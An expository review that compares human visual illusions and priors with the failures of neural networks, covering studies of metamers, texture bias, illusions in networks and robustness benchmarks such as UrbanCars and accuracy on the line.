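### A lighthouse out at sea

Someone standing with their back to a lighthouse at night and watching the beams sweep overhead may see them coming from a second lighthouse, far away in front. Staff on Lady Elliot Island in Australia say visitors routinely ask about offshore lighthouses that don't exist. In *A Bayesian Account of the Phantom Lighthouse Illusion*, Kemp, Xu and Cropper (2026) explain the illusion by a prior about distance, which they take from measurements of real places.

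The measurements are laser scans of 76 outdoor scenes, from forests to shopping districts, which record the distance to the nearest surface in each direction. Surfaces tend to be furthest away straight ahead and get closer as one looks up. On a dark night a beam of light offers almost no information about its distance, so Kemp and colleagues assume that people see each part of it at the average distance for that direction. That average is far shorter than the beam's true distance. On a beam 30 m up that passes directly overhead, a point 2° above eye level is about 800 m away, but the scanner could not record anything beyond 120 m.

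The same error affects how fast the beam seems to move. The speed a viewer infers is roughly the speed at which a point crosses the field of view multiplied by its inferred distance. The far end of the beam really moves fastest because it is furthest from the lighthouse. But if the viewer stands well away from the tower, the nearest part of the beam crosses the view much faster than the far part, and the underestimated distance to the far part is too small to make up for the difference, so the far end seems to move more slowly. Kemp and colleagues propose that people take the slower end of a beam to be its source.

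For a lighthouse 30 m tall, they calculate that people within 67 m of the tower should locate the source correctly, and people further away should begin to see the phantom. An older explanation holds that perspective misleads people, because the beams converge in the image as railway tracks do. If so, the phantom would appear at any distance from the tower.

Kemp and colleagues tested this in virtual reality and analysed data from 30 people. When participants judged whether the source was in front of them or behind, the median changeover was 75 m (95% interval 51 to 95 m). When they adjusted their distance until the beam seemed to sweep horizontally overhead, the median was 112.5 m. The prior also predicts that a level beam will seem to bend towards the ground, and people had to tilt it upwards by about 10° before it looked level. The prediction that a beam running sideways at a constant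 distance in front of the viewer should seem to lean towards them failed, as one method of measurement suggested that it did and the other suggested the opposite.

### Choosing the prior to fit the illusion

Critics object that a Bayesian explanation can accommodate any illusion. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argue in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012) that theorists have so much freedom in choosing their assumptions that they can often fit the data after the fact.

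A theorist can explain the same answers with different priors by changing the assumed likelihoods. Suppose people see a certain figure as a bump 80% of the time, and that this percentage reflects the posterior probability. The posterior odds are then 4 to 1, and the prior odds are 4 to 1 divided by the likelihood ratio. If the theorist assumes that a bump and a hollow are equally likely to produce the image, the prior must favour bumps by 4 to 1. If the theorist assumes that a bump is eight times as likely to produce it, the prior must favour hollows by 2 to 1. Both priors fit the answers perfectly, and a suitable prior could be found for any other percentage. The theorist can also choose how people turn probabilities into answers. In Adams and colleagues' 2010 model, people choose each interpretation as often as it is probable, while in Kemp and colleagues' main model, they average over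 all the possibilities.

To answer this objection, researchers can measure a prior independently of the illusion it is meant to explain. The laser scans are the clearest example, because nobody adjusted them to fit the illusion. In the touch experiments, researchers instead change people's experience and predict which way their judgements will move.

The lighthouse study only partly answers the objection. Kemp and colleagues registered their prediction and collected their data before they had the scans. They used a prior based on artificial scenes to predict a changeover between 50 and 100 m, and the figure of 67 m came later. Other reasonable assumptions about how people use the prior change that figure to 54 m or 120 m. But every version they tried produced the illusion, whereas the simplest perspective account puts the changeover at 0 m, which the data exclude. They also accept that it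 would seriously undermine their model if a careful test with real beams confirmed that its prediction about sideways beams fails.

The light-from-above prior does less well by this standard. Most natural light comes from overhead, which matches the general tendency, but nobody has identified anything in the world that matches the leftward bias of 15° to 22°. Researchers inferred that bias from the same judgements it is supposed to explain, so for now it describes them without explaining them.

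## Human and network failures compared

A network may call a cow on a beach a camel, and a person may see a crater as a dome. Both answers would usually have been right in the past. Both errors may have occurred because a prior learned from experience outweighed the image.

Stated this loosely, the claim is almost impossible to refute, since Bayes' rule can describe nearly any error as the effect of some prior. It becomes testable when we split it into four predictions:

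- Errors lean towards what was common in past experience, and their direction changes if the experience changes.
- Errors become more common as the object evidence weakens, and mostly disappear when it is strong.
- Other cues in the scene can correct the error.
- New experience shifts the prior about as quickly in networks as in people.

A viewer of the shaded disc uses a nuisance prior about the light to fill a gap in the evidence, whereas the network's context prior conflicts with clear evidence of the cow in the beach photograph. A fairer comparison would give people and networks the same kind of problem.

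### Networks that expect light from above

*Multistable Shape from Shading Emerges from Patch Diffusion* (2024) tests networks on a problem much like the shaded disc. The networks are diffusion models, which take a shaded image and turn random noise into a surface shape step by step, so the same image can lead to different shapes on different runs. The researchers trained two networks on the same shapes, one with light from above and from below equally often, and the other with light from above in 80% of its images. They then gave both networks an image that looks hollow if the light comes from above. Over 50 runs, the first network produced a fairly balanced mix of answers, while the second produced hollows more often.

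The lighting in a network's training images can therefore be enough to give it a preference like the one people show with shaded discs. The researchers could choose that lighting, which isn't possible with the lighting a person grows up with. But they tested only one image, so the result is weak evidence about how strong the preference is, or whether a visible shadow would override it as it usually does in people.

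### Unusual poses and viewing time

Researchers can weaken the evidence a person receives by showing a picture very briefly. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, did this with pictures of 3D models of 51 kinds of object, some upright and some rotated, with no background. People and networks chose between two names for each picture. Twelve people saw the pictures for 40 milliseconds and another twelve for 150. Flickering noise then replaced each picture to cut short further processing. Everyone later saw the same pictures for as long as they liked, two seconds on average.

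With unlimited time, people named 98.9% of the rotated objects correctly. Five image classifiers were almost perfect on upright objects, but the best of them scored 70.1% on rotated ones, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the vision-language models also did much worse on rotated objects. The exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which scored 97.7%. Its result suggests that the gap is not inherent in neural networks. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't show how well current models would do.

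The choice of pictures was somewhat unfair to the networks. Ollikka and colleagues included 45 rotated images because another network, EfficientNet, had misclassified them, and they used its incorrect label as the wrong option. But on the rotated images that EfficientNet had classified correctly, people were still nearly perfect and the best classifier scored 82%.

Brief viewing lowered people's accuracy on rotated objects to about the networks' level, a much larger drop than on upright objects. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) suggests this happens because the brain uses recurrent processing, in which later stages send signals back to earlier ones. People take longer to recognise an object the further it is turned from upright, whereas a feed-forward network, which passes information once from input to output, does the same amount of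 computation on every image. The effect of viewing time fits the paper's hypothesis, but it would also fit other explanations in which hard images need more processing.

If hurried people and networks failed for the same reason, they should fail on the same pictures. A measure called error consistency tests this while allowing for agreement by chance. Let p₁ and p₂ be the accuracies of two observers who make independent mistakes. They will both be right, or both be wrong, on a share of images equal to

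c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

If c_obs is the share on which they actually agree in this way, then error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Suppose a person and a network are each right on 70% of images. By chance, they would both be right on 49% and both wrong on 9%, so they would agree on 58%, which gives a κ of 0. If they agreed on 79%, κ would be 0.5, and if they failed on exactly the same images, κ would be 1. Using κ, Ollikka and colleagues concluded that even people who saw the pictures briefly made different mistakes from feed-forward networks.

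The pictures had no backgrounds, so this experiment can't show how people and networks differ in their use of context. The five-legged animals come closer to testing a prior against the evidence. People made many mistakes only when they had a fifth of a second to look, while VLMs gave the usual number of legs even for sharp pictures that they could process in full. Strong evidence therefore corrected the error in people here, as predicted, but not in those models.

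### Texture and shape

People and networks might also fail differently because they use different features of the object. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested this with images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of clocks. People mostly classified these images by shape, while convolutional networks mostly classified them by texture. Many researchers took this to mean that such networks are inherently biased towards texture.

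*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) objects to the design of that test. The added texture also carried colour and fragments of outlines. It covered the background as well as the object, so the networks received more texture evidence than shape evidence. People answered by clicking on silhouettes of the objects, which may have encouraged them to go by shape. More generally, a preference between two conflicting cues doesn't show how much a network depends on either one in an ordinary photograph, where they agree.

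Burgert and colleagues measured dependence by removing one kind of information at a time. They showed 20 people 800 photographs from 16 categories for 200 milliseconds each, in one of five versions. They cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt an object's overall shape. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as a wheel or an ear. A filter that smooths fine detail but keeps edges reduced texture, and a greyscale version removed colour. They divided accuracy on each altered version by accuracy on the originals.

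A ResNet50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced and 83% when the overall shape was disrupted, but only 28% when local shapes were broken up. That change was also the most damaging for people, but they kept 76%. With a modern training recipe, ResNet50 kept 62% when local shapes were broken up, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept 65%. Much of the difference between people and the basic ResNet50 was therefore due to training rather than to convolution itself. Some other convolutional networks, including EfficientNet and MobileNet, still depended heavily on local shape.

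The texture result is less decisive than the title implies. The researchers measured a nearly identical filter and found that it removed only about half of the texture, so the network might have lost much more accuracy without the rest. They had also chosen most of the photographs because a ResNet50 classified them with very high confidence. The two studies are compatible if a network relies mainly on local shape in ordinary photographs but on texture in images made so that texture and overall shape conflict. Such a network might give the same answer as a person for an intact photograph while using smaller pieces of it.

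### Model metamers

Each of those tests targets a difference that someone already suspected. Model metamers can reveal invariances that nobody thought to look for. In colour vision, metamers are lights with different mixtures of wavelengths that look the same because they stimulate the eye's three types of colour sensor equally. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, applied the idea to networks. They constructed pairs of images that look different but produce nearly the same responses inside a network, as follows:

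1. Feed a photograph x into a trained network and record the responses of all the units at a chosen stage k.
2. Replace the photograph with random noise, x′.
3. Measure how far the responses to x′ are from the recorded ones, and adjust the pixels slightly to reduce the distance. Leave the network's weights alone.
4. Repeat until the responses nearly match, so that f_k(x′) ≈ f_k(x), where f_k gives the responses at stage k.
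5. Keep the result only if the match is much closer than for two randomly chosen images and the network gives x′ the same label as x.

In a feed-forward network, everything after stage k depends only on the responses at stage k. If x and x′ produce the same responses there, they also match at every later stage, and the network cannot recover the information that distinguished them. For instance, if a stage kept only an image's average colour, a photo of a cow and the same photo with its pixels shuffled would be metamers.

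Feather and colleagues then asked people to assign original photographs and metamers to one of 16 categories. If the network discards only information that people also ignore when they name objects, people should still recognise the metamer, even if it looks different from the photograph. A person can see that two cows differ and still call both cows.

The researchers tested ten visual networks, five of them pretrained on larger data sets than the others. Metamers from early stages resembled the photographs and were easy to recognise. Many metamers from the latest stages looked like noise, and human recognition fell close to chance (6.25% with 16 categories), although the networks still classified them correctly. Tests on ordinary photographs would not reveal this form of excessive invariance.

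Networks generally failed to recognise each other's metamers. Other networks mostly failed on the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet50, and the metamers that people found hard tended to be hard for other networks too. If recognising objects required discarding as much information as these networks do, different networks should discard roughly the same information and recognise each other's metamers. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has *idiosyncratic invariances*, which its task does not require and which neither people nor other networks share.

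Networks trained without labels had the same problem at late stages. Networks trained on images with altered textures, to make them rely more on shape, had it too, so texture bias can't explain the result.

Networks trained adversarially, on images slightly altered to fool them, produced metamers that people could recognise more easily. Training with random alterations of the same size did not have this effect. Other networks also recognised these metamers better, which suggests that adversarial training removes some of the invariances specific to individual networks. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, however, a network's degree of robustness did not significantly predict how recognisable its metamers were.

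Feather and colleagues changed the architecture of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. They smoothed its responses before subsampling, which Azulay and Weiss had blamed for sensitivity to small shifts, and people recognised metamers from its intermediate stages much better. Another version of AlexNet, with a first stage modelled on the brain's visual cortex, was as robust to adversarial noise as the smoothed version, but its metamers were harder to recognise. Even in the best cases, people recognised late-stage metamers less well than photographs.

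People might have idiosyncratic invariances too, but nobody can record enough brain activity to construct the corresponding images. The improvements from training and architecture suggest that a recognition system doesn't need such invariances, but they don't prove that human vision lacks them. Passing the test would also mean little by itself, since a program that copied its input unchanged would pass. The result is strong evidence that these networks and people ignore different things, but weaker evidence about their mistakes on ordinary photographs, because cameras almost never produce images that resemble noise.

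### Searching for metamers with human feedback

In *MAME* (2026), Kamao, Ono and colleagues start with human perception. They alter a photograph in small steps until a person can tell it from the original, and use a network only to choose directions in which to alter it.

The network is an adversarially trained ResNet50. The researchers measured how strongly each pair of filters responds together over the whole image at an early, a middle and a late stage. These measurements describe texture but not where things are in the image. For each stage, the researchers extracted the three main directions in which the measurements vary across 1,000 photographs. On every trial, a person saw the original image and an altered version in random order, then saw one of them again and said which it was.

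The program made the next alteration smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after a mistake. The size settles where the chance of two correct answers in a row is 50%. If p is the chance of one correct answer, then p² = 0.5, so p is 70.7%.

The eight participants needed larger alterations to notice changes in early-stage features than in middle- or late-stage ones. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network's early stages match human vision less well than its later stages. Feather and colleagues found the worst mismatches late in the network, but they were looking for differences that a network discards and people notice. Their result is compatible with that of Kamao and colleagues, who looked for differences that a network registers and people miss. Kamao and colleagues also used the kind of adversarially trained network whose metamers people recognise more easily.

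Their result is weaker evidence about object recognition, because the pictures appeared 4° to 12° away from where people were looking and the task was to notice a change rather than name an object. The three directions per stage also cover only a small fraction of the ways an image can change.

### Illusions in networks

A grey square looks darker on a white background than on a black one. If a network's response to the square shifts in the same direction when the background changes, researchers say the network shows the illusion too.

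Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested small networks trained only to remove noise or blur from photographs. Across five brightness illusions, the simpler networks' responses shifted in the same direction as human perception in about 80% of cases. The researchers suggest that such illusions arise in any system that performs basic visual tasks on natural images. However, a 17-layer denoising network reproduced only two of the five, and its shifts were tiny. When the researchers measured the illusions in the units used for human experiments, they also found differences between the networks and people. They warn against treating these networks as models of human vision.

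The review *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes illusions that arise in networks on their own from those that appear after training on human judgements. It describes networks trained on human judgements that closely matched people's answers and sometimes exaggerated the effect. This is poor evidence of a shared cause, because any sufficiently flexible program can learn to copy people's answers. The review also lists errors that people don't make, such as giving a different answer when pixels change very slightly.

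In *MindSet*, Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026) looked for illusions in 15 larger networks that had no such training. One was the Ebbinghaus illusion, where the surrounding circles affect how big a central circle looks. The team trained a simple readout on scrambled versions of the figure to estimate the central circle's size from a network's internal responses. They then applied the readout to the real figure to see whether its estimates shifted as people's do.

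The networks generally showed no human-like shift for the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads change the apparent length of a line. Most showed the Jastrow illusion, in which the lower of two identical arcs looks longer, but some estimates were about ten times the true size. The main results came from whichever layer showed the largest effect, and the pattern often varied considerably between layers.

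The evidence for shared expectations is stronger in image and video generators. Fukiage (2026), in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, used the generators' training objective to measure what they expect. Such a model learns to undo noise that someone has added to an image, and its prediction error L is a rough measure of how improbable the image is under the training distribution. The error also depends on how complicated the picture is, so Fukiage compared pairs of images with nearly the same content:

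u = L(altered image) − L(original image).

A positive u means the alteration made the image harder to predict. Fukiage then correlated u with the drop in people's ratings of how natural the image looked.

One set of alterations used the Thatcher illusion, in which turning the eyes and mouth upside down makes an upright face look grotesque but is hard to notice when the whole face is inverted. On a standardised scale, people's response fell from 2.73 for upright faces to 1.09 for inverted ones, and the median response of the 25 generators fell from 2.24 to 0.84. Across individual pairs of faces, the median correlation between a generator's response and people's ratings was 0.75.

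The other set altered shadows, reflections and the direction of light in rendered scenes. Like people, the leading generators were more sensitive to a wrong shadow when the object had a distinctive outline, such as a teapot. Error also rose for objects directly above an altered shadow, which suggests that the models use relations between parts of a scene. But they responded weakly to reflections of the wrong colour, which people found very unnatural. The median correlation with people's ratings was 0.33, so a typical generator accounted for only about 11% of the variation in those ratings. The best generator reached 0.64, or about 41%.

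These correlations support the idea that people and generators learn similar expectations from similar images. The study measured naturalness, so it doesn't show that those expectations lead to similar mistakes in recognising objects. People also select many of the training images, so the data may reflect human preferences directly, although one model trained only on ImageNet reached a correlation of 0.58 on faces.

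### Speed of relearning

There is little direct evidence on whether networks revise their priors as quickly as people. Gomez-Villa and colleagues mention a claim that networks need hundreds of thousands of times more information than people to reach human-level performance on a task. That claim is about learning a task, which is different from revising one expectation, and it doesn't account for how much a person had learned before the task began.

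People and networks may be easier to compare by what happens to the old prior than by speed. People who learn a new light direction in the laboratory seem to keep their usual assumption for other settings, whereas Llama-3.2-11B got worse at ordinary questions after training on misleading cues. The model may have replaced its old expectation rather than adding one for a particular context, as people seem to do, but the tasks are too different to establish this.

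### What a matching error can prove

Biscione and colleagues argue that researchers too readily infer a shared mechanism from similar behaviour. Cues in photographs are correlated, so a network that recognises objects by texture can predict the responses of a visual system that recognises them by shape. They cite a finding about Brain-Score, a benchmark that rates networks partly by how well they predict brain activity. For two visual areas, the scenes' backgrounds accounted for most of the networks' success. A network could therefore seem brain-like because it relies on spurious context, which also makes it fail when an object appears in an unusual setting, such as a beach.

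They propose a "severe" test, one that a model would probably fail if the claimed similarity were false. Researchers would vary one cue at a time, as psychologists do, and check whether people and networks respond alike. Finding a few illusions that affect both people and networks doesn't meet this standard, especially if the researchers looked at many illusions and many layers.

Defenders of network models replied to an earlier version of this criticism in 2023. Tal Golan and colleagues describe deep networks as "not a single hypothesis but a language for expressing computational hypotheses". On this view, a failure to show the Müller-Lyer illusion counts against the networks tested, and researchers can try another architecture or training method. Feather and colleagues' results lend this reply some support, since changes to architecture and to training each made metamers more recognisable.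 James DiCarlo and colleagues argue that understanding human vision requires models that work on actual images and a common way to evaluate them. Many psychological theories of illusions can't take a photograph as input.

The reply protects the general approach by treating networks as a language, which can't be false. But this means that only a specific network with specific training can explain a human error, so researchers have to test that network severely. Biscione and colleagues accept that networks are useful and expect that researchers can build ones that pass many of their tests.

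Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, take a position between the two. They call networks valuable tools but "promising—but not yet adequate" models of how people recognise objects. They think a good model should predict people's answers, including which images they get wrong, and help explain them. Networks often predict well, but the interactions among their millions of connections are hard to interpret. Wichmann and Geirhos concede that a simple model may never predict something as complicated as object recognition.

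They also warn that scientists tend to turn their tools into theories, and cite the Bayesian account of the brain as an example. The same caution applies to the claim about the beach and the crater, because one formula can describe both failures even if a brain and a network reach their answers in different ways.

A more direct test would give people and networks the same pictures. Researchers could use Bersch and colleagues' composites, in which an object appears on a background that suits another object to a known degree. They could show these briefly to people and measure how often people and networks fail on the same pictures, and how often each names the object that the background suggests. They could then lengthen the viewing time to see whether people recover on pictures where networks fail.

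## Robustness benchmarks and what their scores show

A robustness benchmark is a fixed set of test images that differ in some known way from ordinary ones, together with a rule for scoring the answers. Each benchmark varies something different, so the same model can do well on one and badly on another, and the choice of images matters when researchers compare models.

### What a benchmark changes

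Some benchmarks lower image quality. ImageNet-C (2019) adds noise, blur, fog, compression and similar damage to ImageNet photographs at graded strengths. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) extends the method to question-answering VLMs.

Other benchmarks use images collected in a different way. For ObjectNet (2019), people photographed household objects from set viewpoints and against set backgrounds, so that neither viewpoint nor background is linked to a particular kind of object. WILDS gathers data sets from practical problems, and Miller, Taori and colleagues describe three of them in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). In FMoW, the training data are satellite images from 2002 to 2013, and the test images date from 2016 to 2018. In iWildCam, the test images come from camera traps at new sites. In Camelyon17, they are slides of lymph-node tissue from breast-cancer patients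 at a new hospital. Such shifts usually change several nuisance variables at once.

A benchmark can also change the link between label and context, as Waterbirds and ImageNet-OOC1k do. The CelebA hair-colour task is another example because it has few blond men. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues) introduced UrbanCars, which places cars in town or country scenes, and ImageNet-W, which adds a watermark to ImageNet photographs. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced CounterAnimal. According to *SwordBench* (2026), CounterAnimal contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the iNaturalist app, divided into those with usual backgrounds and those with unusual ones, such as polar bears on grass.

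The CelebA and UrbanCars scores below come from *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026), and the CounterAnimal scores come from *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025). The rows from before 2025 are included for historical context and provide little information about current models. The table leaves out ImageNet-C and ObjectNet, whose original scores are for networks from 2019.

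| Benchmark | Nuisance | Metric | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-RobustBench | Blur, noise, weather, distortion and others | Largest fall in accuracy over 133 alterations | 26.3 to 33.9 points on MMBench, nine models (March 2026) |
| Camelyon17 (WILDS) | Hospital | Accuracy at a new hospital | About 50% to 95%, for models scoring 95% at familiar hospitals (2021) |
| CelebA hair colour | Gender | Worst-group accuracy | 89.2%, best of 194 models (July 2026) |
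| UrbanCars | Background and nearby object | Worst-group accuracy | 86.4%, best of 194 models (July 2026) |
| ImageNet-W | Watermark | Fall in accuracy | 10.7 points on average (2023) |
| CounterAnimal | Background | Accuracy on usual and unusual backgrounds | 67.9% and 53.4%, one CLIP model (November 2025) |

### Damaged images

ImageNet-C introduced a summary score called mean corruption error. For each type of damage c, researchers add up a model's error rates E over the strengths s and divide by the same sum for a reference model:

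CE(c) = Σ E_model(c, s) / Σ E_reference(c, s)

ImageNet-C averages scores over the types of damage, using AlexNet as the reference model. Lower scores are better, but a model can get a low score just by making few mistakes on clean images.

Saxena and colleagues therefore also divide each drop in accuracy by the accuracy the model gains from seeing the image, which they measure by removing the image. On MMBench, a set of questions about images, Qwen3-VL-8B has a lower (better) mean corruption error than Molmo2-8B (70.8% against 78.2%). But corruption removes a larger share of Qwen's gain from the image, on average 5.2% against 4.4% for Molmo.

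The main comparison covers nine open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, tested on MMBench and on MMMU-Pro, which has harder, expert-level questions. Removing the image lowered the models' scores by 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. A model can therefore look robust on MMMU-Pro because it hardly used the image. Qwen3-VL-4B scored about half a point higher on MMMU-Pro, on average, with damaged images than with clean ones, but that difference is too small to mean much on 532 questions.

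How severe an alteration looked to a person was a poor predictor of how much accuracy the models lost. Strongly darkening the MMBench images lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, while a mild "glass blur", which scrambles fine detail locally, lowered it by 8.1. Resizing artefacts and elastic distortion caused the largest drops. Saxena and colleagues suspect that these disrupt a vision transformer's patches, whereas darkening leaves the layout inside each patch intact. Model size did not explain which models failed. The 4-billion- and 30-billion-parameter Qwen models each lost more than a tenth of their accuracy on 3.8% of the alterations.

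Turning the images upside down cost 10.3 points, mirroring them 6.9 and inverting their colours 10.1. These figures may overstate the problem, because the alterations are not nuisances for every question. If a question asks which of two people is on the left, mirroring the picture changes the right answer, but the benchmark keeps the old answer as the correct one. Colour inversion does the same to a question about the colour of a car. (VLMBias avoids this by changing the right answer on purpose.)

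### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues tested whether robustness simply comes with being a better model. They plotted accuracy on ordinary test images against accuracy under a shift for more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour rules to large networks. For most shifts, the points lay close to a single rising line. A line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between models on ImageNet-V2, a re-collected ImageNet test set, and 98.4% on FMoW. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, changing a model's size, training time or number of training images moved it along the same line.

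The line is straight only when accuracy is plotted as Φ⁻¹(accuracy), as Miller and colleagues do, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. Equal drops on this scale can be different drops in percentage points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every model loses 0.5 in Φ⁻¹(accuracy). A model with 84.1% ordinary accuracy then falls to 69.1%, while a model with 97.7% falls to 93.3%. The second model loses about 4 points instead of 15, but both lie on the same line, so its smaller loss doesn't show special resistance to the shift. Only a model above the line has such resistance.

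Some shifts weakened or broke the linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data. On Camelyon17, models with the same 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals ranged from chance to 95% at a new one. Adding Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 photographs also weakened the relationship. On iWildCam, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed one line, while networks trained from scratch followed another with much more scatter.

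Where accuracy under shift rises linearly with ordinary accuracy, improving ordinary accuracy is apparently enough to make a model robust. This seems to conflict with the example of cows and camels, in which relying on the background raised accuracy in training but lowered it under a shift.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the benchmarks are at fault. In the worked example, suppose 85% of a benchmark's new images have matching backgrounds, down from 95% in training. The rule that uses the background then scores 89.2% and the rule that ignores it scores 84.1%, so the background rule wins on both test sets, as accuracy on the line predicts. If only 50% of the new images match, the background rule drops to 65.6% and loses. Both benchmarks contain a real distribution shift, but only the second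 one penalises reliance on the spurious cue.

Salaudeen and colleagues call a benchmark of the first type misspecified for testing spurious cues. They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on such a cue, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading data sets they audited still show accuracy on the line. The audit drew on WILDS and DomainBed, another collection of shifted data sets, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025).

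The same article gives a medical example. In one set of chest X-rays, patients with a collapsed lung often had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on tubes would do well at any new hospital where most patients had already been treated, but it would miss the untreated patients, for whom the diagnosis matters most.

A benchmark that exposes a spurious cue will not show the line (a strong positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy), but the line can also be missing for other reasons. Gaussian noise, for example, weakens the correlation without changing any background. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) finds that noisy data combined with nuisance features can even make it negative. Anyone who picks benchmarks only because they lack the line may therefore end up with badly labelled ones.

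Even if accuracy under shift rises with ordinary accuracy across a whole benchmark, some of its images may be ones where relying on the spurious cue leads to errors. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such images in existing test sets. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, they trained thousands of models and searched the shifted data for images that the models with the best ordinary accuracy got wrong, separating out those that were simply hard to classify. In the subsets they found, which sometimes made up more than half of a test set, models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to have lower accuracy under the shift. A search for this pattern is bound to find some images that fit it, so it matters that the images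 in each subset also had something recognisable in common.

### Why UrbanCars has two cues

Waterbirds has one planted cue, the background. Li and colleagues suspected that a method could pass such a test by shifting a model's reliance to another cue, so they built UrbanCars with two. Each image has a car in the centre, a town or country scene behind it and an object to its right, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The label is the type of car: sedans and hatchbacks count as urban, trucks and vans as country. The background matches the car in 95% of training images, and the object does too, independently of the background. Both match in 90.25% of images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. In the test set, all eight combinations of car type, background and object are equally common.

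"A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma" found that many existing methods for removing one shortcut made models rely more on another. The log-odds sum shows one way this could happen. Suppose a model combines the object evidence from the worked example, which is right 84.1% of the time by itself, with two independent cues that each match 95% of the time, and then only the background term is removed.

| Test images | Rule using both cues | Background term removed |
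|---|---|---|
| Both cues match | Almost 100% | 99.3% |
| Only the background is wrong | 84.1% | 99.3% |
| Only the nearby object is wrong | 84.1% | 31.8% |
| Both are wrong | 2.6% | 31.8% |

The weight on the nearby object is unchanged, but a matching background no longer offsets a misleading object, so accuracy on images with misleading objects collapses. A trained network could also increase that weight, which would lower accuracy on these images further.

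In this example, worst-group accuracy rises from 2.6% to 31.8%, which looks like a clear improvement. For this reason, Li and colleagues also report three gaps, which measure how far accuracy falls from its level under training conditions when only the background is wrong, only the object is wrong, or both are wrong.

A second cue comes from ImageNet itself. Many of its training photographs of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, probably because the pictures came from carton factories. ImageNet-W puts a similar watermark on every validation image. ResNet50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. CLIP-type models were less affected, but their accuracy on cartons still rose by 12 to 16 points. LAION, a collection of captioned web images used to train some of them, also contains watermarked cartons.

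One row of their results shows how hard it can be to tell whether a remedy has moved the problem. The watermark reduced overall accuracy less for a ResNet50 trained on images with altered textures than for the ordinary network (17.3 points against 26.7), but it raised accuracy on cartons more (52 points against 40). The network trained on altered textures therefore relies less on the watermark by the first measure but more by the second. The validation set has only 50 cartons, so the second difference is six photographs.

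### Model size and worst-group accuracy

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos tested 194 publicly available CLIP-type models, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. Each model chose between descriptions such as "a photo of a sedan car" and "a photo of a truck car". The researchers did not train the models further on CelebA or UrbanCars, so any reliance on context came from the original training on web images.

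The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare rankings: 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly and 0 that they are unrelated.

| Factor | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

ImageNet accuracy correlated only weakly with performance on UrbanCars (0.27). Three models scored 83.0%, 83.1% and 85.0% on ImageNet but had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 86.4% and 73.6% on UrbanCars.

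Large models often differ from small ones in more than size, for example in their training data, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. In 26 such comparisons, the larger model was better on ImageNet 25 times and scored 2.6 points higher on average. On CelebA it was better 10 times and worse 16 times, and scored 0.6 points lower on average. On UrbanCars it was better 12 times and worse 13 times, and scored 4.2 points lower on average.

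That last average is weak evidence that increasing model size lowers accuracy. The 26 comparisons are all the pairs within 11 groups of models, so some models are counted more than once. In the published scores, the whole loss comes from two related families, SigLIP and SigLIP2. Their nine comparisons average a loss of about 15 points, while the other 17 average a gain of about 1.5. The differences are also erratic. In one group, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 34.4%, then rose to 50.4% as the models grew.

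The correlation between model size and accuracy was weaker when the context conflicted with the car. It was 0.52 when the background and nearby object both matched the car, 0.49 when only the background conflicted, 0.25 when only the object conflicted and 0.16 when both did. The correlation between the amount of training data and accuracy stayed between 0.50 and 0.61 across these types of image. Sarridis and colleagues infer that larger models are better at using context, which helps only when the context is right. This fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that more accurate networks were also better at using backgrounds.

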